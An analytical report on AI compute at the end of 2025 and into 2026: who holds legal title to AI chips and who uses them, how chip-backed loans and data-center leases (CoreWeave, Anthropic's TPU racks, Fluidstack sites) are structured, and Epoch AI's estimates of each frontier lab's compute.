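Epoch AI rounds this to 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e at about 2.3 H100e per chip. Those 600,000 chips are about 15% of the 4 million TPUs that some analysts expected for 2026, and 15% is the middle of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic's share.

| Rule | Who gets the chips | Change to the totals for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal title | AI XPV's SPV | A new owner with 1.4 million H100e, ahead of Oracle |
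| Share of equity | Apollo, through Atlas SP | The same 1.4 million, for about 2% of the money |
| Right of use | Anthropic | A new entry with 1.4 million, ahead of Oracle |
| All TPUs count for Google | Google | Google rises from about 5 million to 6.4 million |

The table doesn't show which company consolidates the SPV because the published terms don't make this clear. Atlas SP holds the equity, but Broadcom bears much of the risk and gains important powers if Anthropic defaults. Broadcom has a strong reason not to consolidate the SPV, since a company cannot report revenue from sales to an entity it consolidates.

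The last row shows the result of extending Epoch AI's convention, which counted every TPU as Google's through 2025. Epoch AI said it would revisit this once Broadcom began selling TPUs to others. Google neither owns AI XPV's racks nor has the right to use them, so its claim is the weakest of the four. Including the racks in both Google's and Anthropic's totals would double-count 1.4 million H100e. Air Street Press avoids this problem only because its counts by owner cover Nvidia GPUs, not TPUs.

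The table compares a future fleet with past totals, so it shows the size of the effect but doesn't forecast the ranking. If the SPV's payments keep pace with deliveries, the $24 billion expected by summer 2027 corresponds to about 70% of the racks, or 1 million H100e. The final number may be higher than 1.4 million H100e, since the companies promised "more than" 1 gigawatt. At the $26 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's cost model, $34.5 billion would pay for 1.3 gigawatts, or about 1.8 million H100e.

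Broadcom and its partners want the platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. If the chips provide as much computing capacity per watt as the TPUv7, 20 gigawatts would be about 28 million H100e, compared with the roughly 20 million H100e that vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

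## Chips and data centers pledged as collateral

Anthropic leases its AI XPV racks from a company that owns them. CoreWeave instead borrows money, buys chips through its subsidiaries and pledges them to the lenders. The borrower still owns the pledged chips and can use them or rent them out. The lender can seize and sell them only if the borrower defaults, meaning it breaks the terms of the loan, usually by missing a payment.

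Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts pledged chips as the borrower's. This makes sense while the borrower keeps paying, because the lenders don't decide what the chips are used for. But the borrower usually can't sell the chips or pledge them again without the lenders' consent, so it gives up some of an owner's rights even if it hasn't defaulted.

### CoreWeave's chip-backed loans

CoreWeave's main chip-backed loans are "delayed draw term loans" (DDTLs), which it draws in stages as it buys equipment. CoreWeave (2026) listed five of them in its report for the first quarter:

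| Loan | Final repayment due | Effective interest rate | Owed, December 31, 2025 | Owed, March 31, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | March 2028 | 15% | $1.55 billion | $1.44 billion |
| DDTL 2.0 | August 2030 | 11% | $5.04 billion | $4.43 billion |
| DDTL 2.1 | March 2031 | 9% | $2.74 billion | $3.00 billion |
| DDTL 3.0 | August 2030 | 9% | $0.34 billion | $1.70 billion |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2032 | 7% | None | $1.26 billion |
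| Total | | | $9.67 billion | $11.82 billion |

These loans made up 47% of the $25.1 billion that CoreWeave owed in March. Most of the rest was bonds, convertible notes and financing from equipment manufacturers.

The borrower of DDTL 4.0 is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII (CCAC VIII), a subsidiary that can draw up to $8.5 billion until June 2027. CCAC VIII also owns the GPUs, according to Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026). The lenders have a claim on substantially all of CCAC VIII's assets and on 100% of its shares, according to a CoreWeave filing on FinancialReports.

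The collateral includes customer contracts as well as chips. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that the debt is backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the size of the loan. Meta's payments should repay the whole loan by 2032 without refinancing. However, Exame, citing an analysis by the rating agency Morningstar DBRS, reports that the payments depend on CoreWeave making the promised capacity available. The lenders could therefore lose money if CoreWeave ran the chips badly, even if Meta could still pay and the chips kept their value.

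The loan's covenants, the promises a borrower makes to its lenders, keep the chips and the income inside CCAC VIII. They limit its ability to sell assets, take on more debt, pay dividends, merge or do certain deals with other CoreWeave companies. It must hold enough cash for about three months of debt payments and operating costs. It must also repay early if control of the company changes, so a buyer can't take over the chips along with the loan.

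From mid-2027 at the latest, CCAC VIII must also maintain a minimum debt service coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = income available for debt payments ÷ debt payments due

The minimum is 1.15. If $100 million of debt payments are due, CCAC VIII needs at least $115 million of income to make them.

DDTL 4.0 is "non-recourse", so the lenders can claim the subsidiary's assets but generally can't make CoreWeave itself pay. Lenders were stricter with DDTL 5.0, a later $3.1 billion loan that relies on two large customers without investment-grade credit ratings, so they seem to care more about who rents the chips than about the chips themselves. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*, CoreWeave pays 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate on that loan. That is twice the margin on the floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0. The minimum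 coverage ratio is 1.35, and the parent company guarantees the debt, according to a filing on FinancialReports.

Resale and rental values matter more for DDTL 5.5, a $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave (2026) announced in August. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only three. To repay the lenders, CoreWeave will have to renew those contracts or find new customers for chips that are two or three years old.

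CoreWeave's total debt had risen to $46.9 billion by the end of September, with $10.6 billion due within a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026). Its seven chip-backed loans probably make up little more than half of that. They would total about $25.7 billion if CoreWeave had fully drawn DDTL 3.0, 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5 and had repaid nothing on the older loans since March.

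### Five data centers for Anthropic

Five projects have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Anthropic's use. Fluidstack, the neocloud that will run the sites, rents the capacity from the project companies and supplies it to Anthropic. Epoch AI lists the power available for computing equipment and the debt at each site:

| Site | Sponsor | Power for computing | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
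|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
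| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion | $10.6 million |

At 1,700 watts per chip, the five sites could hold about 840,000 TPUv7s, the equivalent of 1.9 million H100s. The construction debt is secured by the buildings and the rent, not by the chips. AI XPV's lenders have a separate claim on the racks it leases to Anthropic. A default on the construction debt could therefore force the chips to move without changing who owns them.

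Lake Mariner, in western New York, shows how many companies can be involved in one site:

| Role | Company |
|---|---|
| Owner of the land | Somerset Operating Company |
| Owner of the first two buildings | Akela Data, a TeraWulf subsidiary |
| Tenant of the buildings | Fluidstack |
| User of the capacity | Anthropic |
| Lenders | Institutional investors, at 7.75% interest |
| Guarantor of the rent | Google |

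Fluidstack starts paying rent and Google's guarantee begins when TeraWulf delivers each building. Until then, the lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to finish it. Each lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options.

Google guarantees $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner and received warrants (rights to buy shares) for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements with Fluidstack*. It guarantees $1.3 billion at Abernathy, according to Paul, Weiss' *TeraWulf Expands Data Center Partnership with Fluidstack*. Each guarantee equals the debt at its site, so Google appears to be protecting the lenders rather than guaranteeing all the rent the landlord expects.

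### If Fluidstack stops paying rent

TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes the agreement between Akela, Fluidstack and Google for the first two buildings. It sets out what happens if Fluidstack misses a payment:

1. Akela notifies Google. Google can prevent a default by announcing within 15 days that it will pay, and then paying within 30 days of receiving the invoice.
2. If the rent remains unpaid and a default occurs, or if Fluidstack becomes insolvent, Akela sends Google a default notice. Google has 30 days to check the facts and choose what to do.
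3. If Google takes over the lease, it pays the overdue rent and replaces Fluidstack as the tenant. The parties have 15 days to sign the new contract, and it takes effect even if they don't.
4. If Google instead lets the lease end, it pays a termination fee for the benefit of the lenders and receives shares in Akela.

If Fluidstack is behind on rent but not insolvent, Google can also cover the missing payments and delay its choice while Akela tries to collect from Fluidstack.

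Google has less freedom under the agreement than TeraWulf's summary and Epoch AI suggest. Both describe taking over the lease and paying the fee as alternatives, but during the first six years Google must take over the lease unless the installed equipment can use less than half of an agreed amount of power. Google would therefore have to become the tenant once the buildings are full of TPUs.

The termination fee could make Google a part owner of the site, though not of Anthropic's leased racks. Google's share of Akela would equal the fee divided by the total development cost. If the fee were $1.5 billion and the development had cost $2 billion, Google would get 75% of Akela.

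Anthropic could lose the use of the buildings even if it has paid Fluidstack on time. If Google takes over the lease, it must offer a transition period of up to 12 months, on commercially reasonable terms, to any Fluidstack customer that needs at least 200 megawatts, or to the company that holds title to that customer's equipment. Anthropic probably qualifies, though the agreement doesn't name it. After the transition, Google could keep Anthropic as a customer or use the space for its own chips.

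If Google became the tenant, a count by chip owner would not change. The site might move from Fluidstack to Google within weeks in a count by operator. A count by user would change only if Anthropic had to move its work elsewhere.

### If a chip-backed loan defaults

A default at CCAC VIII could change who owns the chips. Suppose CoreWeave fails to provide enough working capacity, Meta pays less, and CCAC VIII can no longer pay its lenders:

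| Step | What probably happens | Operator | Owner under Epoch AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income falls short | CCAC VIII draws on its cash reserve | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
| Missed payment | CCAC VIII uses any time the contract allows to pay, or asks for new terms | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
| Guarantor steps in | No full guarantee exists; under DDTL 5.0 the parent would have to pay | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |
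| Seizure | The lenders take CCAC VIII's shares or its chips | CoreWeave, until the lenders replace it | The lenders |
| Sale or new tenant | A buyer takes the chips, or the lenders rent them out | The buyer or a new contractor | The buyer or the lenders |

Epoch AI has no explicit rule for seized chips, so the last column is an inference. The attribution should probably change at seizure, when CoreWeave loses the power to decide who gets the chips next. But a dataset based on vendors' sales wouldn't show the transfer unless someone reported it.

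Taking the shares would probably be better for the lenders than taking the chips. The Meta contract could remain in place, and the chips could keep running in the same racks. Removing the chips would stop the income and leave the lenders dependent on the price of used hardware. If they took the shares, CCAC VIII would still hold title to the chips, so a count by legal title wouldn't change.

Lenders are unsure what that price would be. Chuang and Liu, in *Banks chase risky chip loans*, report that such lending is still at an early stage in Asia, partly because of concerns about valuing chips over the longer term. A lawyer they quote warns of "rapid depreciation, technology obsolescence and volatile rental rates".

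No lender is publicly known to have seized and resold a large AI cluster. It is unclear how well the separation between CCAC VIII and CoreWeave would hold if CoreWeave went bankrupt. The subsidiary's assets are meant to be out of reach of CoreWeave's other creditors, but the subsidiary still needs someone to run its chips.

### Disruptions so far

CoreWeave's lenders have not had to test these terms, but investors consider a default quite possible. In late November 2026, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about 13.14% of the insured amount per year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026). If creditors expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, the implied chance of default over five years is:

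1 − e^(−5 × 0.1314 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 67%

This figure is close to Freedom Bunker's 68%. It probably overstates the real risk, because sellers of such insurance also charge for bearing uncertainty. The figure also applies to the parent's debt, not directly to DDTL 4.0.

CoreWeave's interest costs were four times its operating income in the third quarter, but rental prices for its older Ampere and Hopper chips rose 30% to 50% from the previous quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Higher rents make it easier to repay loans and find new customers for pledged chips.

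New American export rules have disrupted financing in Southeast Asia, though no loan defaults have been reported. The rules require cloud providers to show that their end customers don't include restricted Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker reports that a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud for chips intended to serve ByteDance is on hold. Operators in the region are also selling installed chips, including an unusually large number of Nvidia B300s. They appear to be selling the chips by choice rather than losing them to lenders as collateral.

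DayOne, a data center landlord, told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia, after the US Commerce Department put Speedmatrix and its parent, Megaspeed, on a trade blacklist. The relationship will end within 90 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Toxic Tenant* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had replaced Megaspeed with a different tenant in February.

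Citi and JPMorgan have added export-control terms to a proposed $6.6 billion loan for Bridge, and a violation of those terms could let them declare a default. Lenders could then have a claim on a data center even if the borrower had made every payment.

### Whether a dataset should flag pledged chips

Pledged chips should be counted in the borrower's total, because lenders neither use them nor rent them out before a default. Flagging them would still be useful, because it would show which fleets could change hands quickly if a customer or a cloud company failed.

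Public filings are a better basis for flagging a loan as backed by chips than for estimating how many chips it covers. CoreWeave discloses the borrower, the amount owed and the type of collateral, but not the number of GPUs. At about $50,000 per Blackwell GPU, CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan would pay for 170,000 GPUs if fully drawn. That is about 425,000 H100e, or half of CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025. But by the end of March, CoreWeave had drawn only enough for about 63,000 H100e. The true numbers could be higher if the loan covers only part of the hardware's price, or lower if much of the money goes toward installation.

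Some pledged capacity can be matched to specific data centers. Proximo's *CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VII, LLC* (2026) links the $8.5 billion loan to data centers in Dalton and Chester and two buildings in Ellendale. But the page's title names the wrong subsidiary. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2025) lists CCAC VII as the borrower of a different loan, DDTL 3.0, so a researcher who relied on the title could assign the four sites to the wrong loan.

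Loan records occasionally identify individual machines. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* describes a Bloomberg report about a Shanghai company that pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips for a $14 million loan and listed the rack's serial number. US rules prohibit shipping these chips to China without a license, so official sales figures for China would not include them. At $50,000 per chip, the rack would cost $3.6 million, so the loan may have had other collateral, or the chips may have cost far more in China.

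Most private companies publish much less about their loans than CoreWeave does. A useful flag for pledged collateral would therefore need an "unknown" category, or CoreWeave's fleet would look unusually risky just because its debts are public. The flag should also distinguish pledged chips from pledged buildings. Otherwise, readers could take the $15.2 billion of construction debt at the Fluidstack sites to mean that the same lenders have a claim on Anthropic's TPUs.

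## Counting compute by user instead of owner

A chip may have a legal owner, a lender with a claim on it and a landlord, and still do all its work for another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users dataset of September 2026 counts chips by the lab that uses them. It covers the five American developers that Epoch AI believes have the most compute, and Epoch AI announced these estimates for December 2025:

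| Lab | Median, H100e | 90% range, H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Power capacity as estimated by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet and a guess at the lab's share |
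| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Capacity of the Colossus sites |

A lab "uses" a chip here if the chip is operational and available to it, so a lab that rents 1,000 chips and leaves 100 of them idle overnight still uses 1,000. The totals cover research, training and inference (running finished models). Epoch AI tries to leave out a parent company's other AI work, such as the systems that choose ads for Instagram, but it has no firm definition of "frontier AI" and says the distinction isn't clear-cut.

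### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that has published its total capacity over several years. Its chief financial officer reported 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025 in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). Epoch AI converts these power figures into chip counts in three steps.

1. **Find the power for computing equipment.** A data center's total power also includes cooling and other overheads, and Friar didn't specify which figure OpenAI uses. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that it covers computing equipment only. It also allows for rounding and for errors in OpenAI's own count. At the median, 1,900 megawatts × 0.99 × 1.04 ≈ 1,950 megawatts.
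2. **Find the power per chip.** A server draws 1,275 watts per H100 and 1,833 watts per GB200, a Blackwell chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 1,453 and 2,090 watts. A megawatt therefore supports 688 H100s, or 478 GB200s with the capacity of about 1,210 H100s.
3. **Estimate the mix of chips.** Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling outside China, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so the older chips stay in its fleet.

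The estimates for each year show how much the mix matters:

| End of year | Power | H100e | Added power | Added H100e | Added H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 200 MW | 103,000 | | | |
| 2024 | 600 MW | 386,000 | 400 MW | 283,000 | about 710 |
| 2025 | 1,900 MW | 1,743,000 | 1,300 MW | 1,357,000 | about 1,040 |

The 2024 additions provide about as much computing per megawatt as H100s do. The 2025 additions fall between H100s and GB200s, which implies that roughly two thirds of the new power went to Blackwell chips. OpenAI's computing capacity therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025, while its power grew about threefold.

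A wrong guess about the mix would not change the total much. If Blackwell chips had used only half of the new power, OpenAI would have had about 1.6 million H100e, and if they had used all of it, nearly 2.0 million. The total depends more on what "1.9 gigawatts" covers. If Friar's figure includes cooling and other overheads, the total could be little more than 1 million.

Money provides a separate check. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from these totals how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of 2025, divides by the price of computing, and gets 1.64 million H100e, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million. If spending grew at a steady rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by that December:

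$24.4 billion ÷ (1.64 million H100e × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.70 per H100e per hour

That is slightly above the price of long contracts in August 2025, which is plausible for a customer that signed some contracts earlier, when prices were higher. Because the two methods agree, it is also less likely that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling.

The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, while the spending method has to convert annual spending into a rate on a particular day.

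### Anthropic's capacity, as estimated by OpenAI

Anthropic's total relies on an estimate by its main rival, OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to guess low, since it boasted in the same memo that its own expansion was "materially ahead and widening" (Tangermann, *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*). Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

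Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as Nvidia GPUs, so Nvidia's sales mix can't be applied to its whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 chips took 52% of Anthropic's power, mainly because of the size of Amazon's Project Rainier campus. They provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest of the fleet:

1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

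Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the total by only 15%, from 1.30 to 1.11 million H100e.

Anthropic's reported spending seems to imply a smaller fleet. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had 74% as much power according to the memo. Epoch AI suggests as explanations that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and that Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper to rent.

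Figures from Anthropic's prospectus support the timing explanation. Tom's Hardware reports computing costs of $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which would leave about $4.5 billion for the second half. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* reports costs of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter. For a fleet of 1.19 million H100e, that is $1.30 an hour per H100e, a reasonable price for a customer with so many Trainium chips and TPUs.

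No one has published Anthropic's power capacity for 2024, so Epoch AI estimates its compute that year from spending. At $1.95 per hour for each H100e, $3.58 billion a year pays for about 209,000 H100e. Anthropic's fleet would then have grown almost sixfold in 2025, but some of that apparent growth may come from the change of method.

### Why the ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide

Google and Meta own most of the chips their labs use, and Epoch AI has fairly good estimates of both fleets. It is harder to estimate how much of each fleet the lab uses.

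For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and estimates that 69% of them were running, or 3.42 million. Google's chief financial officer has said that about half of the company's machine learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half, where Google runs its Gemini models for businesses, and 57% of the internal half:

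3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The same numbers divide Google's running fleet roughly as follows:

| Use | H100e |
|---|---|
| Gemini and other DeepMind models for cloud customers | 0.60 million |
| Other cloud use, including chips that Anthropic rents | 1.11 million |
| DeepMind's research and its models in consumer products | 0.97 million |
| Google's other internal uses, such as ad selection | 0.74 million |

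Google provided only the even split between cloud and internal use, and didn't say whether it was measuring power, money or computing capacity. Epoch AI infers the cloud share by comparing DeepMind with its rivals. Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and used less than 1 million H100 equivalents for all its inference, so business use of Gemini probably also took less than that.

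One clue to the internal half is the $16.8 billion that Google's parent, Alphabet, spent in 2025 on "Alphabet-level activities", mainly shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, about $8 billion of it on computing. Google pays less for the chips DeepMind uses than OpenAI pays to rent chips, so DeepMind could have had as much research compute as OpenAI on a similar budget. But Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of the $16.8 billion went to chips.

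SemiAnalysis's estimate for DeepMind is higher, with training alone taking about 40% of Google's compute. If half of Google's compute goes to internal use, that would leave only a tenth of the total for consumer Gemini, search, ads and everything else internal. Either the estimate is too high or Google's "half" means something other than half of its computing capacity.

Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's overall share at 32% to 67%. Of the 3.42 million H100e running, that is 1.1 to 2.3 million. The uncertainty in this share accounts by itself for most of the width of the published range.

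The calculation for Meta Superintelligence Labs is similar. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that 74% of them were running. Epoch assigns about half of the running compute to the lab and adds a small amount of rented capacity, for a total of about 1 million H100e. Most of the other half presumably runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and ads that people see.

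Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its "core business", which includes recommender systems. This doesn't reveal the lab's share of AI spending, because the core business also needs things other than AI chips. Suppose 70% of the capital expenditure was on AI and the other 30% all went to the core business. Meta's statement would be true whether the core business received 51% of the total or 70%. At 51%, its AI systems would get 21% of the total, and the lab could get the remaining 49%, which is 70% of the AI spending. At 70%, the lab could get only 30% of the total, or 43% of the AI spending.

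The other evidence is weaker. Analysts said on a podcast in mid-2025 that 50% to 60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommender systems, and SemiAnalysis attributes about half of Meta's 2025 additions to the lab. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 33% to 80% and calls that range "pretty rough".

### The two medians for SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because SpaceX has described its Colossus sites in some detail. Epoch AI counts 554,000 H100e there at the end of 2025, plus about 61,000 at other sites and from cloud companies. It also gives a one-in-three chance that part of another 278,000 H100e at Colossus 2 was already running. The resulting median estimate is 635,000 H100e, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

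The announcement gives 615,000 instead. That is the sum of 554,000 and 61,000, so it may come from a version of the model that left out the possible early start at Colossus 2. But the announcement's range begins at 551,000, below the 554,000 listed as certain in the documentation, so other inputs probably changed too. Epoch AI's changelog lists only the initial release and doesn't explain the difference. SpaceXAI ranks fifth with either figure.

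### Models served through a cloud company

A business can buy access to Claude from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft likewise sells access to OpenAI's models. The models run on the cloud company's chips in these cases, and it is debatable whether the lab "uses" those chips. Epoch AI follows each lab's accounting, which leads to opposite answers:

| | OpenAI's models at Microsoft | Anthropic's models at cloud companies |
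|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| Who books the revenue | Microsoft; before 2026, OpenAI booked only a 20% share | Anthropic books all of it and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense |
| Who can reassign the chips | Probably Microsoft | Unclear, but perhaps not Anthropic |
| Counted as the lab's compute | No | Yes |
| Estimated size | Up to about 25% of OpenAI's own total | About 10% of Anthropic's total |

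The 10% for Anthropic is estimated from the $360 million it reportedly paid in 2025 to cloud companies that sell its models. These companies receive about half of the gross margin on the sales. If that margin is between 40% and 80%, they keep 20% to 40% of the revenue, so the sales were worth between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, or 20% to 25% of Anthropic's revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, so these sales needed only about 10% of its total compute. If the sales were worth $1.8 billion, that share would be almost 20%.

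These estimates are still unsettled. In May, Epoch AI put the extra compute at around 25% for both labs, with an upper limit of 50% for OpenAI.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether Anthropic should count its revenue as a "principal", which sells the product and books the full price, or as an "agent", which books only its fee. OpenAI estimated that its own accounting method would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 by $8 billion, from $30 billion. In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected the SEC to examine this point in Anthropic's prospectus.

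For comparing the labs, the bigger problem is that Epoch AI includes this compute for one and excludes it for the other. Treating both labs the same way would increase OpenAI's lead:

| Treatment of compute at cloud companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's: exclude for OpenAI, include for Anthropic | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 46% |
| Exclude for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 63% |
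| Include for both, using the high estimate for OpenAI | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 83% |

This assumes that the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo included the chips that serve Claude through cloud companies, which is uncertain.

The comparison with DeepMind has the same problem. DeepMind's total includes the compute Google Cloud uses to run Gemini models for businesses, but OpenAI's excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for businesses. Including it could put OpenAI well ahead of DeepMind's median estimate instead of slightly ahead.

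Including these chips helps show whose models the world's chips are running, but it may overstate how much compute a lab could move to research, since a cloud company may not release chips that its own customers are using. In April 2026, OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue from its models that Microsoft hosts, so it no longer earns anything when Microsoft's chips run them. Epoch AI says it may eventually estimate this compute as a separate category.

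### Owners and users side by side

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e, nearly all of which other companies owned. Google owned about 5 million, but DeepMind used only about 1.6 million. Comparing these ownership and usage figures directly is misleading, because most ownership estimates count chips sold, while the usage estimates count chips running.

The difference depends on how fast a fleet is growing. If a fleet grows by a constant factor each year and every chip takes the same time to install:

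share running = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(lag in years)

Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so a lag of one quarter means that 72% of its chips were running. Meta's grew 2.8-fold, which gives 77%. Epoch AI's medians of 69% and 74% are slightly lower because it allows for lags of up to two quarters. The table applies Meta's 74% to Microsoft and Oracle as a rough correction:

| Company | Owned | Owned and running | Used by its own lab |
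|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 3.42 million | 1.58 million |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | about 2.6 million | No estimate |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | Uncertain | No estimate |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.72 million | 1.00 million, including some rented |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | about 0.8 million | No frontier lab |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 0.78 million | No frontier lab |
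| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.55 million | 0.55 million | 0.62 to 0.64 million |
| OpenAI | Almost none | Almost none | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | Almost none | Almost none | 1.19 million |

Amazon's total for compute in operation is uncertain because Epoch AI doesn't know whether its Trainium estimate, which relies on Amazon's disclosures, better describes chips sold or chips deployed. The totals for SpaceX and CoreWeave are the estimates given earlier. Epoch AI based those on data center capacity, so they don't need correcting for the lag between sale and deployment.

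The columns can't be added together, because they count many of the same chips.

Google owns about 1.5 million H100e more than the next-largest owner, but no user has a clear lead. OpenAI's median is 160,000 above DeepMind's, and a small change in the lag could reverse their order. In May, Epoch AI estimated that about 4 million of Google's H100e were running, rather than 3.42 million. At the same 46% share, DeepMind would have used about 1.8 million, slightly more than OpenAI.

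### The labs' share of all AI compute

The five labs together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 31% of the capacity vendors had sold. If the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, 16 million H100e were running, and the labs used 38% of them.

With a two-quarter lag, only 12 million H100e would have been running worldwide, but the estimates for DeepMind and Meta would also be lower. The five labs would then have used about 5.6 million H100e, or 47%. Epoch AI similarly concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%, and says that the chips cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add as much as 5 percentage points.

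Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest. Likely uses include recommender systems, language models from smaller developers, models that anyone can download, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Some of the largest AI companies therefore supply chips to the labs and also compete with them for chips.

### What changed in 2026

The dataset ends in December 2025. Later evidence, mostly about money and electrical power, points to rapid growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

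In testimony, OpenAI president Greg Brockman put the company's 2026 compute budget at $50 billion, about three times what it spent in 2025. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of compute by the end of the year. If OpenAI reached that level with chips as efficient as the GB200, it would have roughly 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e.

Announcements of "secured" capacity don't show how much OpenAI has running. In April 2026, OpenAI said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had already passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. Four months earlier, it had only about 1.9 gigawatts running worldwide.

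Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At an average of $1.50 to $2 per H100e per hour, that rate of close to $40 billion a year would pay for about 2.3 to 3.0 million H100e, at least 1.9 times what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The true number of H100e could be lower, since Anthropic pays SpaceX much more than $2 per H100e per hour. OpenAI was probably still spending more, since its budget averages $12.5 billion a quarter, but Anthropic's spending is growing faster, at fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI.

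Some of Anthropic's growth came from the 276,000 H100e at Colossus 1, which moved from SpaceXAI's total to Anthropic's in May. Google's contract with SpaceX should likewise add to DeepMind's total.

A lab with a larger fleet doesn't necessarily serve more customers, because labs also use compute for training and research. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and at least two thirds went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025.

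OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the running total of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag. World capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. With the same growth rate through 2026, the two companies' share would reach 21% if the capacity they use tripled and 28% if it quadrupled.

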